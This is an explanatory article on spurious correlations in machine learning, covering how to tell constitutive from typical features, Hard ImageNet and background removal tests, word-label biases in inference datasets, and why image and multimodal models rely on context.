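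### Would it still belong to the class?

A developer can sort features by asking whether a case without the feature would still belong to the class. If it would not, the feature is constitutive. If it would, the feature is typical if it is more common among members of the class than among other cases in the reference population, and irrelevant otherwise. If an irrelevant feature correlates with the label in a dataset, the correlation must have come from sampling.

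The membership test is a stricter version of a definition in *Salient ImageNet* (2021), which asked crowd workers to judge which visual features belong to an object. The paper defines core attributes as those that are always part of the object's definition, and spurious attributes as those that are likely to occur with the object but are not part of it. Limbs count as core for the class "dog", but they are only typical under the membership test, because a dog that has lost a leg is still a dog. This is a reason not to equate "core" with "constitutive". Developers usually want a model to use many typical features, such as a dog's legs, and to ignore others, such as its lead. *Salient ImageNet* also gives a more formal definition based on a causal diagram, but calls it incomplete because the diagram may omit other confounding factors.

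Here is the test applied to three classes, with two readings of the last one.

| Class | Constitutive | Typical | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Belonging to a species that lives on or near water | Webbed feet; water in the picture | A photographer's signature |
| Keyboard space bar | Being made as the key that types a space | A long, narrow shape; rows of other keys | A date stamp from the camera |
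| Baseball player (somebody who plays the sport) | Playing the sport, though not necessarily now | A uniform; grass and dirt | A website's watermark |
| Baseball player (somebody playing in the picture) | Taking part in a game at that moment | A uniform; grass and dirt | A website's watermark |

The definition of a waterbird refers to water only as a fact about the species, so it does not matter where a particular bird is standing. The test puts webbed feet in the same category as the water behind the bird, because herons are waterbirds and do not have webbed feet. The test therefore gives the developer no basis for using the feet and ignoring the water. That choice depends on the task, as it did for the ecologist who wanted to sort pictures by habitat.

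The definition of "baseball player" is contested. Suppose the dataset contains a photograph of a professional pitcher at a wedding. If the label means someone who plays the sport, the photograph is a valuable counterexample to the correlation between players and grass. If it means someone playing in the picture, the photograph has the wrong label, and adding more like it would make the dataset worse. Under both definitions, grass is typical but not required, because children also play baseball in car parks. People who disagree about the definition can therefore still agree that a model should not use grass to identify players.

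### Hard ImageNet

The best-known dataset of classes with strong cues in their surroundings is Hard ImageNet (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022). Moayeri and colleagues chose its 15 classes from an earlier survey of what one network had learned about ImageNet's 1,000 classes, rather than by whether a class's definition is tied to its context.

That network was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional image classifier, trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input, which makes its internal features easier to interpret. For each class, the survey took the five features in the network's second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class's score, and crowd workers judged whether what each feature detected was essential to the class. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reports that 4,370 of the 5,000 pairs of class and feature were core and 630 were spurious. At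 least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15. The survey also checked whether each feature picked out the same thing in many more images of its class. The feature did so in 96% of the core pairs and 87% of the spurious ones.

Eight of the 15 classes involve sport or swimming: skis, volleyballs, hockey pucks, baseball players, snorkels, swimming caps, balance beams and gymnasts' horizontal bars. The other seven are sunglasses, miniskirts, seat belts, dog sleds, patios, howler monkeys and the space bars of keyboards. The list depends on how the workers understood each class as well as on the network. For example, if a feature for "patio" responded to the house, workers may have marked it as spurious even though the definition of a patio requires a house.

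Moayeri and colleagues needed the exact location of each object to test what classifiers do when it is missing. Crowd workers outlined the object in 19,097 training images and 750 validation images. To qualify, a worker had to outline one object from each class with an intersection-over-union score of at least 0.65. This score is the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover. Workers averaged 0.76 on hidden checks during the work. Five workers outlined the object in each validation image, and a majority vote on every pixel produced the final mask.

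The researchers used the masks to remove the object in three ways. They painted its pixels grey, which leaves a silhouette, painted the whole rectangle around it grey, which also hides the shape, or covered the rectangle with a neighbouring piece of the same picture. They gave the altered images to the ordinary ResNet-50 and to a small DeiT, an image transformer, both trained on ImageNet.

The off-the-shelf DeiT, choosing among all 1,000 classes, still named the missing object's class more than half the time under all three methods. Random guessing would be right once in a thousand. The rate was also several times higher than on 20 more typical ImageNet classes that served as a comparison. Moayeri and colleagues then gave each network a new final layer, trained to choose among the 15 classes only:

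| Accuracy on the 15 classes | Intact picture | Object grey | Rectangle grey | Rectangle covered with neighbouring tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (small) | 96.8% | 84.2% | 80.5% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.3% | 75.9% | 69.4% | 67.4% |

Guessing among 15 classes would give about 7%. Removing the object cost the DeiT only 13 to 16 percentage points.

This result is open to objection because the classifiers had no way to answer "none of these". For a snowy slope with the skis painted out, "ski" may well be the best label available, especially with only 15 to choose from. Grey patches are also unlike anything in the training data. Another of the paper's tests kept the object in the picture, added equal amounts of random noise to either the object or the background, and compared the damage. In many settings noise in the background did more harm, so the networks were using the background even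 when the object was there. Maps of the pixels that mattered most to a decision highlighted gymnasts, dogs, ice and hockey sticks, legs and keyboard keys.

The pictures that Neuhaus and colleagues found on the web avoid both problems. They are unedited and show a spurious feature without the object. Four ImageNet models classified them as the absent object. Some of the pictures contained a different ImageNet class, such as bees on a hummingbird feeder, so the models could have classified them correctly.

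These findings all concern image classifiers from 2023 or earlier. Hosseini and colleagues later used Hard ImageNet to test five multimodal language models, which take both pictures and text. Four were open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, the newest from February 2026, and the fifth was GPT-4o-mini. For each class, GPT-4 proposed objects that often accompany it, and an object detector ranked the pictures by how clearly each of these objects was present. The researchers then asked the models whether the class object was in the picture. The models correctly said yes 93% to 99% of the time when the accompanying object was present and 78% to 93% of the time when it was absent. The researchers probably overestimated these gaps somewhat, because for each class they kept whichever accompanying object produced the biggest gap.

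In a test on three open models, they also removed the parts of the input that contained the class object. The models still reported the object in 32% to 50% of pictures where the accompanying object was prominent, and in 20% to 37% of pictures where it was not. With a completely black image, they reported it 0% to 7% of the time. Newer models, at least those of this size, therefore still rely on context as the classifiers of 2022 did.

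### Whether the cues come from the classes or from ImageNet

These tests measure how much a model relies on the surroundings, but not why the surroundings predict the class. For space bars, seat belts and dog sleds, most of the correlation must come from the class itself. Manufacturers put space bars on keyboards and seat belts in vehicles, so a more careful collector would still find them there.

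Howler monkeys are a mixed case. They live in trees, so leaves and branches usually surround them in the wild. But the pictures that Moayeri and colleagues ranked highest for spurious cues were all taken from below, against the sky, so the viewpoint may be a cue too. The viewpoint depends on where photographers stand, but they stand below the monkeys because the monkeys stay in trees.

Whether the correlation between skis and snow comes from the class definition or from sampling depends on the reference population. Most skis spend most of the year in cupboards, garages and rental shops, so snow would be much less common in a random sample of skis than it is in ImageNet. In a random sample of the photographs that people take of skis, snow would probably be about as common as in ImageNet, because people rarely photograph skis in storage. A developer whose tool will sort holiday photographs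 should therefore treat the snow as a class-definition correlation, but for a tool that identifies lost property at a railway station, it is mostly a product of sampling.

The same reasoning applies to two other features that Neuhaus and colleagues found, feeders for hummingbirds and graffiti for freight cars. Photographers are likely to get close to hummingbirds at feeders, so they probably account for much of that correlation. Graffiti is common on freight cars wherever painters can get into the rail yards, so whether a faithful sample of freight cars contains the correlation may depend on the country it comes from.

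The ImageNet pictures alone are not enough to work out the shares, because they do not show how often skis stand in garages. Besides origin, the 15 classes also differ from the others in that their objects tend to be small and off-centre, which can also make a classifier more likely to use the rest of the picture.

### Single words in language tasks

Words correlate with labels much as water correlates with waterbirds. People who enjoyed a film are more likely to write "amazing" than people who did not, so the word would predict praise even in a perfectly random sample of reviews. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, accept this but still call the correlation spurious, because a competent reader judges the whole sentence, which may be negated or sarcastic.

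They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means that $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every word $x_i$. They consider this a reasonable description of language understanding, and argue that a fair test of understanding must meet it. They also say that using the word helps if the goal is only to classify film reviews accurately, but is a problem if the goal is to find out whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. So here too, whether the correlation is spurious depends on the task.

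To explain how real datasets depart from this ideal, Gardner and colleagues imagine a person who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever the word $x_i$ appears with a negative label, the person rejects the example with probability $r_i$. Half of the examples with the word are positive and all of those stay, while only a fraction $1 - r_i$ of the negative half stays. The share of positive examples among those that contain the word is then

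$$p_b(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1 - r_i)/2} = \frac{1}{2 - r_i}$$

If the person rejects half of the negative examples, the share rises from 50% to 67%. A larger dataset does not bring it down, and it makes even tiny departures easier to detect. The paper's test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share of one label among the $n$ occurrences of a word and $p_0$ is the share that balance would give. SNLI, the inference dataset written by crowd workers, has three labels, so $p_0$ is 1/3. Suppose 35% of a word's occurrences are in contradictions. With 1,000 occurrences $z$ is 1.1, which is unremarkable. With 100,000 it is 11.2, far above the threshold of about 5 that remains after correcting for SNLI's 28,000 different words.

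The researchers found many such words in SNLI, including ordinary words such as "for" and "to" in neutral examples and "near" in entailments. They then tested a trained model on one-word inputs. The model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest $z$ for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so this may not reflect how the model treats the words in full sentences.

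The rejection model fits crowd workers better than it fits film reviewers, because no collection of reviews balanced for "amazing" ever existed for a biased person to draw from. Eisenstein objects that Gardner and colleagues attribute such correlations too narrowly to bias and priming in annotators. In his toy language of restaurant verdicts, "delicious" carried no information because writers negated exactly half the time. If they negate only 10% of the time in good and bad reviews alike, 90% of the sentences that contain "delicious" are positive, even without any selection. He adds that it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. A correlation between pizza and praise could therefore reverse in another population much more easily than one that comes from a word's meaning.

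Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that models need some of these correlations. A person asked who is president of the United States, with no year given, names the current president. That answer may be wrong if the text is set in another year or in a television series. They call it a fallback meaning, and think that removing such associations from the training data would deprive a model of common sense and knowledge of the world. The water behind a blurred bird can serve as the same kind of fallback. The argument is weaker for a test set meant to measure understanding, because a model that always uses the fallback could get a high score.

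Unlike "pizza" and "amazing", the word "not" can be needed to determine the label but isn't enough to determine it. In an example from *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, the premise is that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time. The hypothesis that it will not grow contradicts this premise. With "not" blanked out, a reader can't tell what the label should be. But many sentences contain "not" without contradicting anything.

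Joshi, Pan and He describe this with two probabilities. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature:

$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \;\big|\; X_i = x_i,\, X_{-i} = x_{-i},\, Y = y\big)$$

Here $X_{-i}$ is the rest of the text, and $Y(X_i \neq x_i)$ is the label the text would have had without the feature. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would change that label to $y$. PN and PS are each defined for a single text, and can be averaged over many texts to describe the feature as a whole. They define a feature's spuriousness as $1 - \text{PS}$, using the average, but admit that this may be too strict for language, where context can change the effect of almost any word. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant because its PN and PS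 are both low, while negation has low PS but high PN.

PN is close to a graded version of the membership test, but it does not separate typical features from irrelevant ones. Removing the water behind a duck does not change the bird's class, and neither does adding water behind a pigeon. Both probabilities are therefore zero, as they are for a photographer's signature, even though only the water predicts the class in the world. To find out where a correlation came from, one still has to check how common the feature is in the reference population.

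Negation owes its correlation with contradiction to both origins: to what "not" means and to the habits of the crowd workers.

Joshi and colleagues showed the difference between irrelevant and necessary features by training RoBERTa-large on MNLI, another inference dataset. Their irrelevant feature was two exclamation marks that they added to the text, and their necessary feature was word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that are also in the premise. For each feature, they balanced the labels, trained the model only on examples with the feature or only on examples without it, and tested it on the other kind. Accuracy hardly changed with the exclamation marks. But a model trained on high-overlap examples did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in its training data. This is probably because the two kinds of example require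 different knowledge, such as vocabulary to decide whether "the whole week" means "the entire week" and geography to decide whether somebody in northern Canada lives in a cold place.

They also erased each feature from the model's internal representation, step by step. Erasing the exclamation marks did little harm, but erasing overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the high-overlap examples that were not entailments, because the model needed overlap in combination with other features. Deleting every spurious feature can therefore make a model worse at its task.

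Testing is also harder for necessary features. One can test whether a model depends on a director's name by replacing the name and checking whether the answer stays the same. This test doesn't work for negation, because replacing "not" should change the answer. The alternative is to keep the feature and change the rest of the text until the label is different, but the new text can be difficult in other ways. On sentence pairs with high overlap and no entailment, RoBERTa-large was right 94% of the time when the pairs came from MNLI, but only 56% of the time when they came from HANS, a specially constructed set. The HANS pairs often require understanding passive sentences or words like "probably", which are rare in MNLI, so a low score may reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as a reliance on overlap.

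## Why models that recognise objects in context rely on backgrounds

A correlation between class and background does no harm unless a model uses it. If every bird were clear enough to identify, a model could learn to recognise birds and ignore the water behind them. Models often use the water anyway, partly because context is informative, for people as well as models, and partly because of how training works.

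### Context and human vision

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) showed people drawings of scenes for a fraction of a second and asked whether a named object had been at a marked spot. In some drawings the object floated in mid-air, was far too big, or did not belong in the scene. Viewers missed these objects more often than objects in their usual places.

Hollingworth and Henderson (1998) questioned this kind of result because someone who has glimpsed a kitchen may say yes to "toaster" without having seen one, knowing that kitchens have toasters. When Hollingworth and Henderson redesigned the task so that such guesses could not help, people recognised objects that suited the scene no better than objects that did not. Context may therefore affect people's guesses more than their perception.

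In *The role of context in object recognition* (2007), Oliva and Torralba show how strongly context can influence what people see. In blurred street scenes, viewers see one dark shape as a car and another as a pedestrian, although the shapes differ only by a 90-degree rotation.

Torralba had already built this kind of guess into a computer program in *Contextual Priming for Object Detection* (2003). The program summarised the whole picture with coarse statistics and used them to estimate which objects were likely to be there, where, and how large. If $v_L$ stands for measurements of one part of the picture and $v_C$ for the summary of the scene, the probability of an object $o$ is

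$$P(o \mid v_L, v_C) = \frac{P(v_L \mid o, v_C)}{P(v_L \mid v_C)} \, P(o \mid v_C)$$

The last factor is the probability of the object given the scene alone. The fraction raises or lowers this probability depending on what that part of the picture looks like.

### A best guess that is wrong for one group

Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and 90% of waterbirds but only 10% of landbirds are on water. A photograph shows a landbird on water. The bird is blurred, and its appearance is four times as likely for a landbird as for a waterbird. If appearance does not depend on the background within each class, the odds of "waterbird" against "landbird" are

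$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{9}{4}$$

The probability of "waterbird" is therefore 9/13, or 69%, and the best guess is wrong.

The background can be a better guide to a blurred bird's class than the bird's own appearance. Suppose a dataset has 500 blurred waterbirds, 450 of them on water, and 500 blurred landbirds, 50 of them on water, and each bird has an 80% chance of looking like its own class. On average, 90 of the waterbirds on water and 40 of the landbirds on water will look like landbirds. A bird on water that looks like a landbird is therefore a waterbird in 90 cases out of 130.

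If all the photographs were this blurred, the best rule would ignore the birds, because odds of 9 to 1 from the background outweigh odds of 4 to 1 from the bird. Suppose instead that half are clear, and that in 99% of the clear ones the bird's appearance favours the right class by 99 to 1. The best rule then uses the bird in clear photographs and the background in blurred ones.

| Rule | Average accuracy | Accuracy on landbirds on water | Average accuracy where background and class are unrelated |
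|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only | 89.5% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Background only | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Best combination | 94.5% | 49.5% | 74.5% |

Empirical risk minimisation selects the combination because it makes the fewest mistakes on average. The combination is 5 points more accurate than the bird-only rule overall, but 40 points less accurate on landbirds on water. These birds make up only 5% of the photographs, so mistakes on them hardly affect the average.

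The result also depends on how strong the correlation is. If fewer than 80% of the birds were on their usual background, the odds from the background would be below 4 to 1, and even a blurred bird would be stronger evidence than the background.

### Camera traps and swapped backgrounds

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used pictures from camera traps, which stay in one place and take a photograph when an animal moves in front of them. Each camera's pictures therefore share a background. The researchers trained models on pictures from some sites in the American Southwest, then tested them on new pictures from the same sites and from other sites. The models made far more mistakes at the unfamiliar sites, even in pictures cropped to the animal. The paper also showed a commercial image-tagging service that recognised cows in a pasture but missed them on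 a beach.

A new site differs in lighting, camera angle and mix of species as well as in background. The camera-trap results therefore show that models fail to transfer to new sites, but not how much of the failure comes from models having learned to associate certain animals with certain places.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the background better in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions had the same traces of cutting and pasting, so any difference in accuracy came from whether the background matched the object's class.

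Models were less accurate when objects appeared on random backgrounds, and they could often identify the class from the background alone. When the researchers chose the most misleading background for each object, the model misclassified up to nearly 90% of the objects. They also concluded that more accurate models tend to depend less on backgrounds.

### Why training goes beyond the best guess

The bird example implies that an ideal classifier would rely on backgrounds to some extent. Trained networks can rely on them more, partly because of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn a simple pattern rather than a complicated one that would work as well.

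In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues placed handwritten digits next to photographs, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks, so either image was enough to identify the label. Networks trained on these pairs used only the digit. Shuffling the digits between the classes reduced accuracy to about chance, while shuffling the photographs made almost no difference.

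Digits are simpler than photographs of trucks, but defining what makes a feature simple is harder. Researchers have measured simplicity by the size of the smallest network that can learn the feature, or by the number of straight segments needed to separate the classes. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proposes a measure that suits backgrounds better, based on how much of the feature's variation lies in a few directions. The pixels of a blue background tend to change together from picture to picture, so a few numbers describe most of their variation.

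Their model is linear regression on inputs with two parts, a core part $x$ (the boat) and a spurious part $y$ (the blue behind it). The label $g$ depends only on $x$, plus some noise. To measure reliance on the background, they replace the core part with an unrelated one, $\tilde{x}$, such as a truck, and check whether the output still follows the label of the original boat:

$$\mathcal{C} = \text{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x}, y),\, g\big)$$

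If the model ignores the background, $\mathcal{C}$ is zero. An ideal predictor would ignore the background in this setting, because it adds no information once the core part is known. This differs from the blurred birds, where the water made up for poor evidence.

Ordinary linear regression learns no spurious correlation on average when it has more examples than input dimensions and no regularisation. Developers often add a ridge penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights, because it usually reduces errors on new data, but this penalty also makes the model use the background.

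A small example shows how. Suppose the label equals a core value $x$, and one background pixel $y$ has the same variance as $x$ and a correlation of 0.8 with it. With unlimited data, training chooses weights $a$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x - ax - by)^2\big] + \lambda\,(a^2 + b^2)$$

With no penalty, the solution is $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it is $a = 0.53$ and $b = 0.25$. The penalty applies to squared weights, so two moderate weights are penalised less than one large weight, and the background is similar enough to the object to partly replace it as a predictor.

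If the single background pixel is replaced with nine that always change together, the model can divide the background's weight among them, so each pixel needs a smaller weight. The total weight on the background rises to 0.42, while the weight on the core value falls to 0.44. The background now has almost as much influence as the object, although its correlation with the label has not changed.

Bombari and Mondelli tested the effect of consistent backgrounds on 10,000 small photographs of boats and trucks from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They whitened the backgrounds, which spreads their variation more evenly over all directions. The more they whitened, the less a regression trained on the pictures relied on the background. Its error on new pictures from the same source also rose, because it had lost a useful cue.

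They also prove a trade-off between this error and reliance on the background. The proof requires enough examples for the number of input dimensions, and core features that are uncorrelated and equally variable. Under these conditions, the penalty that gives the lowest expected error on data from the same source lies in a range where $\mathcal{C}$ is positive and still rising with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty on ordinary test data will therefore get a model that uses the background. A smaller penalty would reduce this reliance but increase the test error. A very large penalty would also reduce it, but only by shrinking all the model's outputs towards zero.

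A network can behave as if it had a penalty even when the developer sets none. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for random-features models, whose first layer is random and fixed. When such a model has many more parameters than training examples, it gives nearly the same outputs as linear regression with a positive penalty. The two-layer networks they trained on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks relied on colour or background even with almost no penalty. The proofs don't cover deep networks that learn their own features, so this mechanism is only a possible explanation for what large image classifiers do.

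### Small and off-centre objects

In the bird example, the background determines the answer only when the bird is hard to see, so real classifiers should rely on backgrounds most when the object is small. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested this on ImageNet, along with the effect of the object's position.

In most classes, the objects are close to the centre, and their bounding boxes fill about half of the picture on average. Balance beams are the smallest objects and volleyballs the least central, and both are among the 15 classes of Hard ImageNet.

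The researchers then removed the objects, filled the holes with a program that generates plausible background, and tested ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional classifier, on the resulting images. It recognised the missing object's class more often in classes with small and off-centre objects. The correlation was weak, which the researchers attribute to some classes being inherently harder to recognise than others.

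In a more controlled experiment, they cut out each object's bounding box, shrank it to one of three sizes, and pasted it in the centre or the top right corner of a filled-in background. The background came either from the object's own picture or from a random one. On unaltered pictures ConvNeXt-Base was right 85.9% of the time. On the altered ones its accuracy was:

| Object's share of the picture | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
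|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |

Changing the background lowered performance on central objects by 39 points at the smallest object size and 12 at the largest. Position mattered much less than size. Moving an object to the corner of a random background lowered performance by 4 to 7 points, while shrinking a central one from a quarter of the picture to a sixteenth lowered it by 47.

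Changing the background lowers accuracy both by removing a helpful background and by adding a misleading one. In a second test, Fatima and colleagues used more misleading backgrounds, pasting nine breeds of dog and a box turtle onto scenes from classes such as snorkels and bobsleds, which the network often recognises even when the object is missing. ConvNeXt-Base then identified only 8% of the smallest animals in the centre of the picture and 1% of those in the corner. Even when the animal filled a quarter of the picture, the model was right only 45% of the time in the centre and 17% in the corner.

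The pasted boxes look artificial and contain a little of the original background around the object. Some of the filled-in backgrounds also contain another, unlabelled object of the original class. These problems add noise to the figures but are unlikely to account for gaps this large.

Training that raised accuracy on unaltered pictures did not always help models recognise objects on random backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained with several kinds of data augmentation, which randomly alters the training pictures, scored 80.3% on unaltered pictures, compared with 76.1% for one trained without augmentation. But when objects were placed in the corner of a random background, the network trained with augmentation was less accurate at all three object sizes, scoring 36% compared with 47% at the largest size.

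More accurate architectures did not always depend less on backgrounds, contrary to what Xiao and colleagues had concluded. Hiera, an image transformer, was more accurate than a different ResNet-50 on unaltered pictures (84.5% to 80.2%) and on the smallest central objects with their own backgrounds (49% to 46%). With random backgrounds, however, Hiera recognised 5% of these objects and the ResNet-50 12%. Higher accuracy on a standard test set is therefore not enough to show that a model relies less on context.

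### Backgrounds that vary less than objects

Birds differ in species, posture and viewing angle, while one stretch of water looks much like another. Zawish and Davy (2026) suggest in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* that this difference makes models associate the word "bird" with the background. CLIP models are trained on web images and their captions to give an image and its matching text similar numerical representations, so a background that looks much the same in many bird pictures could match the word more consistently than the birds do.

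To test this, Zawish and Davy divided each picture into 256 patches and compared each patch with a phrase such as "a photo of a bird". On the waterbird benchmark, the background patches matched the phrase better than the bird did in all four groups. The background also matched better than the car on UrbanCars, which shows cars against urban and rural backgrounds. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the spurious attribute is gender, the face matched better than its surroundings.

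The comparison is partly circular, because the direction of the result follows largely from how Zawish and Davy identified the object. An automatic procedure sorted the patches into three clusters without information about where the bird was. Where they expected the background to be the spurious feature, they treated the cluster that matched the phrase worst as the object. For CelebA they reversed the rule.

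Their masking experiment gives more independent support. When they blacked out everything except the cluster they took to be the object, CLIP's worst-group accuracy rose by a relative 26% on Waterbirds and 83% on UrbanCars. Masking would probably have ruined the predictions if the cluster had not contained much of the bird or car. The experiment supports the view that the background misled CLIP, but it does not show that low variation was the reason, because nobody varied the diversity of the backgrounds while keeping the rest constant.

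The same masking reduced worst-group accuracy by 70% on ImageNet-9, Xiao and colleagues' set of images with swapped backgrounds. Removing the background also removes useful information, and an imperfect mask can remove part of the object.

### Multimodal models

Models that take both pictures and text learn from far more varied data than ImageNet classifiers, but they also rely on context. Hosseini and colleagues' SpurLens method ranks pictures by how clearly an accompanying object appears. In their fire hydrant example, Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of the hydrants in street scenes but only 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant in the picture, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

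Four of the five models had larger gaps on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object, than on Hard ImageNet. Llama 3.2 had about the same gap on both. GPT-4o-mini recognised 88% of objects when a typical companion was prominent and 68% when it was absent. The other four models had gaps of 10 to 16 points.

Hosseini and colleagues also asked the models about objects that were not in the picture. The table shows how often the models wrongly answered yes, depending on whether an object that usually appears with the missing one was prominent or absent.

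| Model | 100 ImageNet classes, companion prominent | 100 ImageNet classes, companion absent | COCO, companion prominent | COCO, companion absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 12.1% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 18.8% | 1.9% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 9.0% | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 18.4% | 1.0% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2% | 0.2% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The models made these mistakes 5 to 26 times as often when the companion was prominent. Some of these ratios are large because the rates without the companion are very low, and the researchers chose the companion with the biggest effect for each class. Even so, an error rate of 10% or 20% is a serious problem in a system that reports what is in a picture.

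Telling the models to be careful did not solve the problem. When the researchers instructed three models to focus on key details and avoid misleading background cues, false reports in the presence of the companion rose from 9.5% to 16.4% for Qwen2-VL and from 12.5% to 24.6% for LLaVA. Asking for a general description of the picture first reduced false reports, but it made Qwen2-VL and LLaVA miss more real objects when the companion was absent. Naming the strongest misleading cue in the prompt did not close the gap either.

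The problem may start before the language model is involved. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each Hard ImageNet class from the output of a vision encoder, the part that converts a picture into numbers. The classifiers recognised objects about 6 points better on average with the companion than without it, a gap similar to that of the complete Qwen2-VL. This suggests that the encoder's output already mixes object and context, although the classifiers could also have learned the shortcut from their training pictures.

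Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, describe these mistakes similarly to the bird example. When the object's own part of the picture gives weak evidence, the model answers based on what the scene makes likely. They add that training and tests encourage this when they reward guesses but give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

Researchers took 50 questions from an existing test, half about objects in the picture and half about absent ones. They changed the object in each question but kept the pictures and the correct answers. For a baseball field, they replaced a question about a bat with one about a vehicle, which was also in the picture. For a rural scene with a cow, they replaced a question about a truck with one about a sheep, and neither was in the picture. Four models, including the August 2025 version of GPT-5, had F1 scores of 96 to 100 on the original questions and 58 to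 61 on the new ones. F1 combines the rates of false alarms and misses, and random answers would score about 50.

Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty cannot explain the drop, because the pictures were the same. But the objects were different, and a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be smaller or more hidden than the bat. With fifty questions, a score near 60 has a margin of error of about 14 points. The drop is large even allowing for this error, but its exact size is uncertain.

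Their full benchmark has 2,000 questions about 1,000 COCO pictures. To select objects that were present, they gave GPT-5 a list of the larger things in the scene and had it pick smaller objects that would be unexpected there. For absent objects, they used CLIP to choose those that best matched a similar picture. Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest F1 score of the 18 multimodal models they tested, at 79.6, and GPT-5 scored 78.6. All the present objects were smaller than the median, so these scores reflect difficulty with small objects as well as with context.

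Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, tested the association in the other direction, from object to scene. They showed two models a single object on a grey background and asked which of eight scenes, such as a kitchen, bedroom, forest or coast, it came from. Across 2,392 object-scene pairs, LLaVA-1.5 chose the right scene 59% of the time and InternVL3.5 53%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Both reached about 85% when the researchers accepted any scene in which that kind of object appeared in their data.

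The best predictor of success was how exclusively the object belonged to one kind of scene. The models also did better with larger objects and with objects common in the scene. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in people. The models could sometimes infer the scene even when they failed to name the object. LLaVA, for example, chose the right scene for 42% of the objects it misidentified.

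Vilas and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of an object's patches with and without the surrounding scene. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction, was 0.57 in LLaVA and 0.68 in InternVL. A model's representation of a pan on a stove therefore includes some information about the kitchen, which makes it hard to remove context from the model's decision just by ignoring the background patches at the end.

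Removing the scene from the picture lowered InternVL's accuracy at naming the object from 91% to 76%, but raised LLaVA's from 62% to 71%. The wrong options were objects from the other seven kinds of scene, so a model could sometimes find the right answer by recognising the scene and choosing the object that fitted. This may have exaggerated how much the background helped InternVL. It also makes LLaVA's result more surprising, because the background lowered its accuracy despite being a clue to the correct option.

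### Features that did not pick up the water

Not all models use a background that correlates with the label. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) wanted to use the waterbird benchmark to test a method for separating concepts inside a model. They needed classifiers that had learned to rely on the background, so they trained simple ones on features from three pretrained image models, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP. They dropped the test because, as they write in an appendix, the models "do not seem to catch the spurious correlation in the first place".

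They give no figures or explanation, so the remark is weak evidence. But the bird example suggests why it could be right. If a model's features identify the bird with odds of 99 to 1, a background with odds of 9 to 1 almost never changes the answer. The birds in this benchmark are mostly large and clear, and features learned from huge image collections may be good enough to tell the species apart. In line with this, Hosseini and colleagues consider the benchmark too easy to challenge multimodal models not trained on it.

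By contrast, Zawish and Davy found that CLIP did better on the same benchmark when the backgrounds were masked. The two studies used features differently. Dhimoila and colleagues trained classifiers on labelled bird images, and such classifiers can use any features that separate the classes. CLIP classified the images using only a written description of each class. Whether a model relies on a shortcut therefore depends on how its features are used as well as on what they contain.

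### When the use of context is a fault

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, point out that people, rather than the data, define a task. A patio classifier, for example, should use the house. For a bird classifier, whether using the water is a fault depends on where the model will be used, how serious its mistakes would be and how clearly the bird is visible in the images.

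Using the water to classify blurred photographs is the right policy if the birds the model is used on have the same habits as those in the dataset and only average accuracy matters. In the table for the bird example, this policy raised accuracy from 89.5% to 94.5%. Where background and class are unrelated, it lowers accuracy to 74.5%. A developer who does not know where people will use the model cannot count on the 5-point gain.

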